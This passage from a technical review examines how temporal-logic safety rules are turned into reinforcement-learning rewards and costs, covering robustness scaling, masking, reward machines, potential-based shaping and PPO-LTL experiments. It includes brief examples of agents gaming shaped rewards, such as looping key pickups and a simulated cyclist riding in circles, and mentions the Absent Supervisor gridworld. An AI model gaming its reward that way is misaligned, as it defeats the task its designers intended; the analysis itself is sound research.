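The obvious remedy is to divide each margin by its largest possible value, which requires knowing the environment. In a warehouse where the vehicle can get up to 10 m from the nearest obstacle, the largest distance margin is 9.5 m, so a margin of 0.2 m becomes 0.02. The speed margin becomes 1/10 = 0.1, and distance determines the score. In a hospital corridor where the vehicle can never be more than 1 m from a wall, the same 0.2 m becomes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and speed determines the score. The learner is therefore rewarded for improving its distance margin in the warehouse and its speed margin in the corridor, even though the formula,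 the vehicle's state and the rescaling method are the same.

Fixed scales, such as always counting 10 cm of distance as much as 1 m/s of speed, avoid that reversal. But choosing a scale is a judgement about harm, and a scale that suits shelves may not suit patients.

### What the minimum hides

Because "and" takes the minimum, improving any clause except the worst leaves the score unchanged. This is called *masking*. In the three-step run above, the robot's score was −0.8 because it stopped 1 m from the customer. Had it passed obstacles at a distance of 0.1 m instead of 0.7 m, the score would still have been −0.8.

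The distance to obstacles has no effect on that formula's score until the robot has come within 0.7 m of the customer. The distance margin can never fall below −0.5, its value at contact, and the delivery margin is lower than that until the robot gets this close. A learner that starts 30 m away can therefore drive into shelves for most of its training without losing any score.

The "always" operator masks violations across time in the same way. A run that passes an obstacle at 0.3 m once gets the same score on the obstacle rule, −0.2, as a run that does so fifty times.

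Li and colleagues see the minimum as an advantage because it directs the learner to whatever currently limits the result. A weighted sum needs the right coefficients to do this, and searching for them on a physical robot is impractical. Their argument is reasonable when the margins are on comparable scales and the clauses can be improved one after another, but it is weaker when the safety rule is a masked clause.

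A smooth approximation of the minimum gives every clause some influence. Li and colleagues mention earlier work by Aksaray and others that used one, based on the log-sum-exp function. For margins $a$ and $b$ it has the form

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(e^{-\beta a} + e^{-\beta b}\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the true minimum. With margins of 0.2 and 1.0 and $\beta = 10$, the result is almost exactly 0.2, but the second margin has only 0.03% of the influence on it. With $\beta = 1$ the second margin has 31% of the influence, but the result is −0.17, a negative score for a state that keeps both rules. The right $\beta$ also depends on the units, so this adds a number to choose.

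### A score at every step

Adalat and Belardinelli address the delay with *quantitative reward monitors*, which output a reward throughout the run. Their labelling function returns a number from 0 to 1 for each atomic proposition instead of true or false. "Not" turns $x$ into $1 - x$, and the other operators use minimum and maximum as before.

The monitor is a small state machine with *registers*, stored numbers that it updates at each step. For $F\,\text{near}$, where "near" measures closeness to the customer, one register holds the highest value so far. If the labels are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, the monitor outputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, each multiplied by the formula's weight. The monitor for a larger formula combines the monitors for its parts. Its number of states grows linearly with the length of the formula, while an ordinary automaton's can grow far faster.

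The saving has a drawback, because most of the history is in the registers. In Adalat and Belardinelli's formal definition, the product state contains the machine's state but not the register values, even though the reward depends on them. Two robots can be in the same place with their machines in the same state, even though one earlier reached a closeness of 0.9 and the other only 0.4. The same next move then earns them different rewards, so a policy would also need the register values as input.

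Using numbers from 0 to 1 puts all margins on one scale, but it loses information about violations. For CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, "balanced" is

$$\frac{0.209 - |\text{angle}|}{0.209}$$

up to an angle of 0.209 radians and 0 beyond it. A pole just over the limit and a pole lying flat both get 0. The sign test is gone too, because at an angle of 0.146 radians "balanced" is about 0.3 and "not balanced" about 0.7, although the pole is within the limit.

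The method's software interface relies only on a labelling function, as claimed, but the labels contain knowledge about each environment. CartPole's labels include the limit of 0.209 and a target position of 2. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot has to walk, they include a maximum lean of 0.4 radians and a preferred speed. Adalat and Belardinelli acknowledge that the advantage over yes-or-no monitors depends entirely on how good a measure one can define, "which is domain-dependent".

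They found yes-or-no labels simpler to use on small grids. Straight-line distance ignores obstacles, so it can draw the agent towards places from which it cannot reach the goal. For example, a hospital robot would count as 2 m from its dock even if a wall stood between them.

They compared three rewards in 12 environments: a yes-or-no monitor, a quantitative monitor and the reward function written by hand for each environment. The measure was task completion from 0 to 100%, recorded at the end of each episode, averaged over training and hidden from the agent. Six of the results show the range:

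| Environment | Yes-or-no monitor | Quantitative monitor | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 4.8% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Pendulum | 45.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Mountain Car | 37.0% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 7.4% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| Conveyor Belt | 27.1% | 28.7% | 61.0% |

The quantitative monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in every environment except Frozen Lake. The hand-written reward beat the quantitative monitor in nine of the 12.

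Part of the first result has causes other than the use of degrees. In four environments, including Frozen Lake, the quantitative monitor also used yes-or-no labels. In Acrobot, which had the largest gain, it gave reaching the target height a weight of 50, compared with 10 in the other monitor, and added a reward for speed.

Pendulum and Bipedal Walker are cleaner comparisons because both monitors used the same formulas and weights, but the yes-or-no labels were extremely strict. In Pendulum, "upright" was true only if the cosine of the angle was exactly 1, which a moving pendulum almost never achieves. The completion measure was also an average of the same graded labels that the quantitative monitor used for its reward. The experiments show that agents learn more from a graded label than from a yes-or-no label that is hardly ever true, but they provide less evidence about how graded labels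 compare with yes-or-no labels that have a sensible tolerance.

### A cost between 0 and 1

Robustness used as a reward also keeps rising after the agent has satisfied the rule. A robot already 2 m from the nearest shelf can earn more reward by moving to 3 m, even if this delays the delivery. A constrained learner needs a cost that is 0 whenever the run satisfies the rule.

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, define one as part of a method for learning rules from demonstrations. For a run $\xi$ and formula $\varphi$ the cost is

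$$C'_\varphi(\xi) = \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\rho(\xi,\varphi) < 0] + \frac{1-\alpha}{\Upsilon}\,\text{clip}\big(-\rho(\xi,\varphi),\, 0,\, \Upsilon\big).$$

The first term is a fixed cost $\alpha$ for any violation. The second grows with the size of the violation, which is clipped at the limit $\Upsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\Upsilon = 1$ m, a violation of 0.2 m costs 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and any violation of 1 m or more costs 1.

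This bounds the influence of one terrible run and gives even a tiny violation a nonzero cost. It does not solve the unit problem. If the margins are in centimetres and $\Upsilon$ is still 1, the violation by 0.2 m also has a cost of 1. For any violation of a centimetre or more, the cost again shows only that the rule was broken. Masking remains too, because a formula with several clauses has only one $\Upsilon$, which the designer applies after taking the minimum.

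Because the cost applies to a whole run, Cho and colleagues spread it evenly over the steps. The cost of an action in a given product state is the average cost of all recorded runs that contain it. If ten runs include a left turn at a junction, and two of them later incur a cost of 0.6 each while the rest incur none, turning left costs 0.12. Harmless actions in a bad run are also assigned part of its cost, but those that also occur in many good runs have a low average.

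They set the cost budget to $\varepsilon\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs in a sample and $\varepsilon$ is below 1. One violation among $N$ runs raises the average cost by at least $\alpha/N$, which exceeds the budget. The budget therefore follows from the other settings and doesn't depend on the units, but someone still has to choose $\alpha$, $\Upsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

The learner can still exceed a budget this tight. When Cho and colleagues trained policies to insert a peg into holes tilted much further than in the demonstrations, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule, although the average violation was very small. They attribute this rate partly to the yes-or-no count, which marks a whole run as a violation if a single step breaks the rule, and partly to the Lagrangian method, which accepts some violations in exchange for reward.

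### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

Two papers from 2026 combine STL with reward machines. One of them, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), uses short STL formulas to trigger the machine's transitions. To evaluate a formula before its time is up, the software computes an interval that must contain the final robustness. For example, if a robot must come within 0.5 m of a dock in 20 seconds and has come no closer than 3 m after five seconds, its final robustness is between −2.5 and 0.5. Once the lower end is above 0, the robot has satisfied the formula whatever it does next, so the machine can make the transition immediately.

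One of their experiments shows how much the designer still has to supply. A cart had to balance its pole, move left to region A and then right to region B. The machine gave 1 point per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A and 10 in B. Some policies settled for 2 points per step and never went on to B. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added the formula

$$F_{[100,200]}\, G_{[0,300]}\,(x < 0),$$

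which ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this addition, all ten training runs reached a total of about 3,000 points, while some runs without it had stayed at around 800. The formula works because A is on the left, B is on the right and an episode has 500 steps. A different track would need different numbers.

In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) build the machine from the formula instead. They avoid expected robustness as an objective because it can favour a policy that often breaks the rule. For example, a policy that scores 0.1 on every run always satisfies the formula, but its average is lower than the 0.75 of a policy that scores 2 on half its runs and breaks the rule with −0.5 on the other half.

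Their machine turns margins into probabilities. In one example, a target region runs from 3 to 5, and an agent with margin $z$ is inside with probability $0.5 + z$, clipped to between 0 and 1. At position 3.1, the margin is 0.1 and the probability is 0.6. The machine moves that share of its probability to the state for "inside" and the rest to the state for "outside". The reward at each step is proportional to the total probability in accepting states. Clocks in the machine track deadlines, and the agent sees both the clocks and the probabilities, so the reward depends only on the present.

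Extra margin has no effect once the probability reaches 1, so no clause can dominate just because its numbers are large. The unit now determines the width of the uncertain band around each boundary. With $0.5 + z$, the band is 1 m wide if $z$ is in metres and 1 cm wide if it is in centimetres.

For "and", the machine splits its probability between the clauses and adds up the results, so progress on one clause shows even if another scores badly. This removes the masking, but a high score on one clause can make up for a low score on another. A policy that always satisfies one of two clauses and never the other gets half the maximum return. A policy that satisfies both on 40% of runs and neither on the rest gets 40%, so the learner prefers the first policy, even though it never satisfies the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues prove a guarantee only for policies with the maximum return of 1, which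 satisfy the formula with probability 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested one formula in five simulated environments, from CartPole to a robotic hand. The agent had to move part of the system beyond 3, then beyond −3, return to the middle within 30 steps of visiting either side, and never go past 6 in either direction. These thresholds could stay the same because the researchers first shifted each environment's position signal and multiplied it by an "environment-specific scaling factor". Choosing that factor required knowing how far each arm or cart could move. The machine also has a fixed number of memory slots for open deadlines, 50 in these experiments, and treats any obligation that doesn't fit as a failure.

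The comparison agents used STL robustness as their reward and either a record of past positions or a recurrent network as memory. They did much worse once the formula included the 30-step deadline, while the new machines reached satisfaction rates at or near 100%. Because the agents differed from the machines in both reward and memory, we can't tell from this comparison which of the two mattered.

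A second version of the machine isolates the effect of degrees by keeping the clocks and states but using yes-or-no predicates. It satisfied the formula about as often as the graded version, which mostly achieved larger margins. So to learn the rule in these tasks, the agents needed a monitor that tracked their progress and deadlines, while the degrees mainly affected how far inside the limits they stayed.

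## Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

A monitor can give an agent feedback along the way without using distances or units. If the task is to fetch a key and carry it to a door, the monitor changes state when the agent picks up the key, before the door opens, and a programmer can attach a reward to that change. The agent may then learn to collect the extra reward and neglect the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles.

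### Picking up the key for ever

Take the rule "pick up the key and carry it, without dropping it, to the door":

$$F\big(\text{pickup} \wedge X(\neg\text{drop}\; U\; \text{door})\big).$$

Its monitor has three states, "no key", "carrying" and "done", and dropping the key sends it from "carrying" back to "no key". Suppose that opening the door is worth 10 and ends the run, and that the programmer adds a bonus of 1 whenever the monitor advances but deducts nothing when it goes back. An agent that alternately picks up and drops the key earns the bonus on every other step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is worth

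$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.$$

Opening the door as soon as possible is worth at most $1 + 0.99 \times 11 \approx 12$, so the best policy is never to open it. A larger reward for opening the door would help, but it would have to be about 49 even if the door were one step away, and more in a bigger building.

The potential-based version gives "no key" a score $\Phi$ of 0 and "carrying" a score of 1, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. Picking up the key now earns $0.99 \times 1 - 0 = 0.99$. Dropping it earns $0.99 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, which is worth −0.99 when discounted by one step. The loop therefore earns 0, however often the agent repeats it.

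### Why the extra reward cancels

The same cancellation happens on every path. Over $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because the score of each state in between appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the scores are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing on an endless run. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

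This is the core of the 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues. It holds for any fixed potential, however badly chosen, as long as the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the task. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of reward added to transitions can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. As Bahrpeyma points out, the converse doesn't rule out other forms for a designer who knows something about the environment.

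When the score is defined on monitor states, the theorem applies to product states. Potential-based shaping preserves whatever policy the original reward makes best, even a bad one, so the delivery robot that risked a 10% chance of collision to avoid an 11-step detour will still take that risk after any amount of shaping.

### What happens when a run ends

If a run stops at step $H$, the leftover term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ stays in the return and can change the best policy. Suppose there is no discounting, opening the door gives a reward of 1, and the three monitor states score 0, 1 and 2. The faulty lock opens 20% of the time. Otherwise, the key breaks, the monitor returns to "no key" and the run ends. Trying the lock has an expected return of $0.2 \times (1 + 2) = 0.6$, while standing still with the key until time runs out earns 1, so the agent learns to stand still. Without shaping, trying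 the lock would have an expected return of 0.2 and standing still would earn 0.

The usual remedy, which Bahrpeyma describes, is to set the potential to 0 wherever a run can end. The agent then loses the score it has built up at the last step. An agent that stands still gains 1 for the key and loses it at the end, and trying the lock is again worth 0.2.

Bacchiani proves a lemma for finite, undiscounted runs with a different condition on the final scores. Every run that satisfies the formula must end with the same score $a$, and every run that breaks it must end with the same lower score $b$. If satisfying the formula earns $R$ and a policy does so with probability $P$, its expected return with shaping is

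$$RP + aP + b(1-P) - \bar\Phi_0 = (b - \bar\Phi_0) + (R + a - b)\,P,$$

where $\bar\Phi_0$ is the average score at the start, which no policy can affect. Since $R + a - b$ is positive, a higher return always means a higher satisfaction probability, and the best policies are the same with and without shaping.

The condition excludes partial credit at the end, so a run that ends with the key in hand must have the same final score as one where the agent never found the key. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, trying the faulty lock is worth 0.6, compared with 0 for standing still.

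The lemma covers agents whose only goal is to satisfy the formula. If the robot is also rewarded for fast deliveries, the difference $a - b$ becomes an extra reward for satisfying the formula and can change the best tradeoff between satisfaction and speed. Setting all final scores to 0 avoids this.

### Distance to acceptance

A potential on monitor states doesn't have to be adapted to the environment, unlike the labelling function, the weights and the cost budget, because software can calculate it from the formula alone. The software compiles the formula into a monitor and calculates each state's distance from acceptance, for instance by counting transitions. The potential is minus this distance, so it rises as the monitor gets closer to acceptance.

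Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, use a finer measure of distance from earlier work on robot planning. With $n$ atomic propositions there are $2^n$ possible labels, and if $m$ of them trigger a transition, its length is $\log_2(2^n/m)$, so transitions triggered by fewer labels are longer. A state from which acceptance is impossible gets a large fixed distance, $n$ times the number of monitor states.

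In their example, an agent on a grid must collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one. Three propositions, one for each flag, give eight labels. Once the agent has one flag, four of the eight labels include the other flag, so the distance is $\log_2(8/4) = 1$. The starting state has distance 2, and the state after touching yellow has distance $3 \times 5 = 15$.

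If final states are handled correctly, a programmer can copy such a table from the warehouse to the hospital without checking it, and the best policy in the hospital will still be the one that is best under the unshaped reward. Copying a table of violation costs does not guarantee this.

However, the distances contain no information about the map. In the flag example, the starting distance of 2 comes from a transition in which the agent collects both flags at once, which two of the eight labels allow. The agent can never make that transition because the flags are in different cells. Collecting them one after the other would count as $3 + 1 = 4$.

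The same monitor transition can also take one move in one building and a thousand in another. An agent that moves at random from the closed end of a corridor needs $n^2$ moves on average to reach a key $n$ cells away, which is 100 moves for 10 cells and a million for 1,000. Shaping based on the monitor doesn't shorten this search, because every position before the key has the same score.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* clarifies this limit by showing that shaping acts as a set of initial guesses. A learner that keeps a table of estimated action values makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if each entry started at its state's potential. The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, as most table-based learners do. If the potential depends only on the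 monitor state, every position has the same initial guess until the agent finds the key, so the guesses don't guide its search.

The monitor's potential can divide a long search into shorter ones. Suppose an untrained agent finds the key in one run out of 100, and then reaches the door in one out of 100 of those runs. With a reward only at the door, it needs about 10,000 runs to succeed once. With shaping, it gets feedback on the key after about 100 runs, and once it fetches the key reliably, it needs about 100 more to find the door.

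A designer who has a map can do better by using Ng and colleagues' methods for constructing potentials from distances and subgoals. Such a potential guides the agent at every step but applies only to the mapped building. If it is wrong, learning may take longer, but the best policy remains the same.

### How much shaping helped in small grids

Bacchiani's experiments used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every product state at every time step. He compared a reward given only when a run satisfied the formula with the same reward plus shaping. By the lemma, both rewards have the same best policies, so the comparison can show how shaping affects learning.

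Two of the tasks came from a published benchmark for shielding. In SGW9, a 9 × 9 grid, the agent had to visit coloured cells in order without hitting a wall, and stay off bombs after touching them several times in a row. SGW15, a 15 × 9 grid, added a moving enemy. The other tasks in the table below came from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds. Absent Supervisor required the agent to reach a goal without incurring a punishment while its supervisor was away. Whisky-and-Gold required it to reach the gold without drinking whisky, which would make its later moves unreliable.

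| Task | Reward on acceptance only | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| SGW9 | satisfying policy in 0 of 28 training runs | 28 of 28 |
| SGW15 | satisfying policy in 0 of 11 training runs | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor | satisfaction probability 0.5 in all 50 | 1 in all 50 |
| Whisky-and-Gold | satisfaction probability 1 in all 50 | 1 in all 50 |

On the first two tasks, the unshaped learners failed with up to 2 million episodes, while the shaped ones needed at most 3,000. Training on the environment's own task reward, without the formula, also failed on both tasks with up to a million episodes. In Whisky-and-Gold, rewarding acceptance alone was enough, so shaping did not improve the final result.

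The SGW results don't show that distance in the monitor is sufficient guidance. The SGW9 formula has a single proposition for having visited all the colours, so its monitor registers no progress after the first or second one. It does register a collision with a wall immediately, and that feedback may have provided much of the benefit. Bacchiani's lemma also allows a potential that depends on the time step and the whole product state, which could include information about the map.

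All these environments are small enough that Bacchiani could calculate the true optimum exactly and check each learned policy against it. He acknowledges that their small size limits claims about deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table. Shaping also does not determine which of several equally good policies a learner settles on, which matters for his audit of unused clauses.

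### Tasks that never end

The cancellation argument changes for a robot that cleans a building indefinitely and tries to maximise its average reward per step. Without discounting, a potential on states adds a total of $\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ over $n$ steps. Its contribution to the average goes to 0 as $n$ grows, so the best policy again stays the same.

An earlier method, by Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, gives scores to actions as well as states. The extra reward for a move is

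$$\Phi(s', a^*) - \Phi(s, a),$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in the next state according to the original task. These terms cancel only while the agent takes the best actions. An agent that takes low-scoring actions instead can collect extra reward, so the best policy for the shaped task may differ from the original one. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't use the policy that is best for the shaped task. They learn action values under shaping, add the potential back to each value and choose the action with the highest sum. They prove that this recovers the best policy for the original reward.

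Their formula expresses advice that the best policy need not follow. For a robot that collects rubbish, the advice was "always keep a human in view", since rubbish is more likely to appear near people. The potential is highest for actions after which the robot can guarantee that it will follow the advice, and lower for the rest. The software finds those actions by searching the product of the monitor and the environment, which requires information about which moves are possible in the environment. Unlike distance to acceptance, this potential has to be recalculated for each building.

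Jiang and colleagues tested the method on area sweeping, pole balancing and a grid world, and measured how fast the agent's average reward rose. The same algorithm learned faster with shaping than without it. When the advice was correct, a shield that enforced it did at least as well as shaping. Wrong advice prevented the shielded agent from learning the best policy, but the shaped agent still learned it, and did so faster than the unshaped agent.

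### Paying for each step once

Another way to stop the key loop is to reward each monitor transition only once until the agent next reaches acceptance. *CyclER*, introduced in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024), does this for rules that require the agent to reach acceptance repeatedly. The policy also receives a record of the transitions already rewarded, because its future rewards depend on it.

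In one task, an agent must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding blue. Its monitor has several paths to acceptance, but one requires visiting red, then green and yellow at the same time, which is impossible on this map because the regions don't overlap. CyclER finds a usable path from the agent's experience, without a map. When the agent reaches acceptance or the run ends, CyclER scores the recorded steps against every path. A path with $k$ transitions gives $1/k$ for each one completed. If the agent has visited red and then green, the impossible two-step path gives 1/2 and the three-step path gives 2/3, so CyclER uses the three-step path.

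CyclER's rewards are not differences in a potential, and their guarantee is weaker than Ng and colleagues' theorem. Shah and colleagues prove that the best policy under CyclER satisfies the rule with a probability within $\epsilon$ of the highest possible, provided that there is a step $M$ after which no failing run visits an accepting state. The discount factor, which applies once per visit to an accepting state, must also be at least $(1-\epsilon)^{1/(M+1)}$. For $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $M = 1{,}000$, this minimum is about 0.99995. $M$ depends on the environment, so a discount factor that is high enough in one environment may be too low in another.

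They tested CyclER with PPO in three simulated environments with continuous movement, where the agent could also earn rewards unrelated to the rule. The table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state per run:

| Environment | CyclER | Unshaped reward | Unshaped reward, no other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatWorld (coloured regions) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| ZonesEnv (robot among zones) | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
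| ButtonsEnv (buttons and moving obstacles) | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The unshaped agents mostly ignored the rule and collected the other rewards. In FlatWorld they earned an average of 103 from these rewards, compared with 45 for CyclER. Two agents trained on robustness-based rewards also never reached acceptance in ZonesEnv or ButtonsEnv.

About two visits in a finite run are evidence that the agent can repeat the task, but they don't measure its probability of repeating it forever. In ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv, CyclER also used distances to the next region or button, which people had to define for each environment. The proof assumes fixed rewards of $1/k$, so it doesn't cover the version that uses distances.

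### Rewards that adapt to failure

Potential-based shaping does not help when the task is impossible. If the office is locked, every policy satisfies the task with probability 0, and shaping preserves that tie. Kwon and colleagues want the agent to complete as much of the task as it can, which requires changing the objective.

They begin with a reward equal to the reduction in distance to acceptance. To prevent loops, they give no reward for a transition if the monitor can later return to the state before it. In the example with the key, this stops the agent from gaining reward by dropping the key, but also removes the reward for picking it up.

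Even without loops, fixed rewards for progress can favour the wrong policy. In the flag example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a limit of 25 steps, one policy collects a blue flag in 10 steps but then runs out of time. A second takes 16 steps to reach the orange flag and 4 more to reach another blue one, which completes the task. A third walks into the yellow flag after 5 steps, which ends the run. The table compares their returns under several rewards. The potential-based column uses minus the distance as the potential, 0 at the end of a run and a reward of 1 for completing the task:

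| Policy | Reward for progress | Progress, with a penalty for waiting | Potential-based | Progress, after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag only | 0.39 | −1.15 | 2.00 | 0.39 |
| Both flags | 0.34 | −1.33 | 2.14 | 13.85 |
| Yellow flag | 0 | −0.69 | 2.00 | 0 |

The reward for progress favours stopping at one flag, because discounting reduces the value of the longer route. Adding a small penalty for each step without a monitor transition makes the problem worse, because the best policy is then to walk into the yellow flag, which ends the penalties soonest.

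Kwon and colleagues fix this by adjusting the distances during training. After a set number of episodes, the software checks how often the agent completes the task. If the rate is too low, it adds a constant $\theta$ to the distance of the closest state the agent has reached and of every state further away. This increases the reward for the next advance. With $\theta = 100$, collecting the second flag earns 101 instead of 1, which makes the policy that completes the task the best by far.

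A reward can change during training without changing the best policy. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change at every step, as long as the extra reward is $\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$, which uses the new potential for the state the agent enters and the old one for the state it leaves. The intermediate potentials still cancel when the discounted extra rewards are summed. Kwon and colleagues' rewards don't have this form, so they can change which policy is best, as intended.

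Their theorem states that after some unspecified number of updates, an optimal policy for the adapted reward makes the best possible progress through the monitor. It defines a policy's progress as the state closest to acceptance that the policy has any chance of reaching, so a policy that completes the task 1% of the time counts the same as one that completes it 99% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the highest satisfaction probability.

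Kwon and colleagues tested their adaptive rewards on an office grid, a taxi grid, a box of moving balls and a simulated running robot, each in a deterministic version, a noisy version and a version where the task could not be completed. They ran 10 trials per method and measured how often the agent completed the task and how many subgoals it achieved. The adaptive rewards generally did better than reward machines with potential-based shaping, most clearly in the impossible versions, where the reward-machine methods failed to learn effectively. Counting subgoals suits a method designed to maximise partial progress, but the adaptive agents also completed the whole task every time in most of the deterministic versions.

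The exception was the noisy office, where two of the reward-machine methods did better, possibly because the adaptive agent settled on fetching coffee from the nearer machine, which left it with a longer route to the mail and the office. For the adaptive method, Kwon and colleagues recommend small values of $\theta$ and frequent updates when a task may be impossible, and larger values and rarer updates when it is feasible, so a designer has to guess in advance whether the task can be completed in the building.

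## What reuse has been shown in experiments

Researchers have tried three kinds of reuse: applying the same conversion procedure in a new environment, giving a trained agent a new formula in a familiar environment, and moving a trained policy to a new environment. PPO-LTL's experiments test only whether the procedure can be reused.

### PPO-LTL among coloured zones

In ZonesEnv, Zhang and colleagues trained every agent for 200,000 steps with each of three random seeds. They compared PPO-LTL with plain PPO and three other methods. PPO-Lagrangian has a cost budget but no temporal monitor. PPO-Shielding blocks unsafe actions, and PPO-Mask overrides them with a preset response such as hard braking. They tested two versions of PPO-LTL, A with a cost limit of 0.05 and B with a limit of 0.07.

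| Method | Reward | Wall-hit rate | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | 3.7 ± 2.1% | none |
| PPO-Mask | 10.14 ± 2.82 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | none |
| PPO-Shielding | 15.92 ± 0.55 | 12.0 ± 2.0% | none |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | 0.00 |
| PPO-LTL, version A | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 4.3 ± 3.5% | 0.0048 |
| PPO-LTL, version B | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 4.7 ± 3.1% | 0.0018 |

Plain PPO hit walls least often, but its lead over PPO-LTL is much smaller than the variation between seeds. The wall-hit rate is also a poor test of PPO-LTL, because the temporal rules did not cover walls. The published table omits the important measure, which is how often each agent broke a rule such as "avoid blue until green".

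Zhang and colleagues report a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian, which is why they call its high reward deceptive. They state that both PPO-LTL versions strictly follow the temporal rules, but the text gives no violation cost for either version or for plain PPO.

By the end of training, the multipliers were so small that a violation cost of 1 counted for less than 0.005 of reward, and PPO-LTL's reward and wall-hit rate were close to plain PPO's. The agents may have learned to follow the rules early, after which the multipliers fell, or the multipliers may never have been large enough to change the agents' behaviour. A violation rate would distinguish these two explanations.

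Zhang and colleagues also varied the cost limit from 0.03 to 0.10. The average reward stayed between 17.9 and 18.6, which they take as evidence of stability. But they raised the multiplier's learning rate along with the limit, so the test can't separate the effects of the two settings. The reward would also be stable if the costs had hardly any effect.

### PPO-LTL in a driving simulator

The CARLA agents drove in a single simulated town and trained for 100,000 steps, again with three seeds. Their input was an image labeled with the type of object at each pixel, measurements of the car's own state, and the monitor's state. Here version A had a cost limit of 0.02 and version B had 0.1. The table omits TIRL-SAC, another safe-learning method, which had a collision rate of 0.336.

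| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Episode length | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 4,030 | 8.0 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 ± 0.129 | 0.083 ± 0.111 | 9,460 | 7.3 |
| PPO-Mask | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 0.010 ± 0.012 | 1,338 | 38.0 |
| PPO-Shielding | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 | 93 | 164.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 6,616 | 103.0 |
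| PPO-LTL, version A | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 703 | 154.3 |
| PPO-LTL, version B | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 4,859 | 10.0 |

Version A's collision rate was 45% lower than plain PPO's. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the three seeds, the difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in route completion is much clearer, at about ten times its standard error. Version B completed about 18 times as much of the route as plain PPO, but the average car still covered less than a quarter of its route.

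The meaning of "collision rate" in the table is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues define violation rates as violations divided by steps. By that definition, plain PPO's 8.0 collisions in 4,030 steps would give a rate of 0.002, but the table reports 0.262, so the columns must measure different things. Version A has the lowest collision rate in the table but 19 times as many collisions as plain PPO, in much shorter episodes.

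Version A, which had the lowest collision rate, finished training with an average cost of 0.25. That is far above its limit of 0.02, if the two figures are in the same unit. Version B's cost of 0.08 was below its limit of 0.1.

### Changing the limit and the rules

Zhang and colleagues tried three other cost limits in CARLA. Together with the two main versions, they give this picture:

| Cost limit | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
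|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.229 ± 0.153 | 0.033 ± 0.035 |
| 0.02 (version A) | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| 0.05 | 0.273 ± 0.199 | 0.020 ± 0.023 |
| 0.1 (version B) | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 ± 0.130 | 0.045 ± 0.059 |

A looser limit should allow more collisions, but the collision rate goes up and down as the limit rises. Unless other settings also differed between these runs, differences between seeds probably explain much of the pattern. The two versions in the main comparison are also the best two of the five.

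Version A's limit in ZonesEnv was 0.05, so the row for 0.05 shows what happened when the same limit was used in CARLA. The collision rate was slightly higher than with plain PPO. The results vary too much to prove that the limit doesn't carry over, but they aren't evidence that it does.

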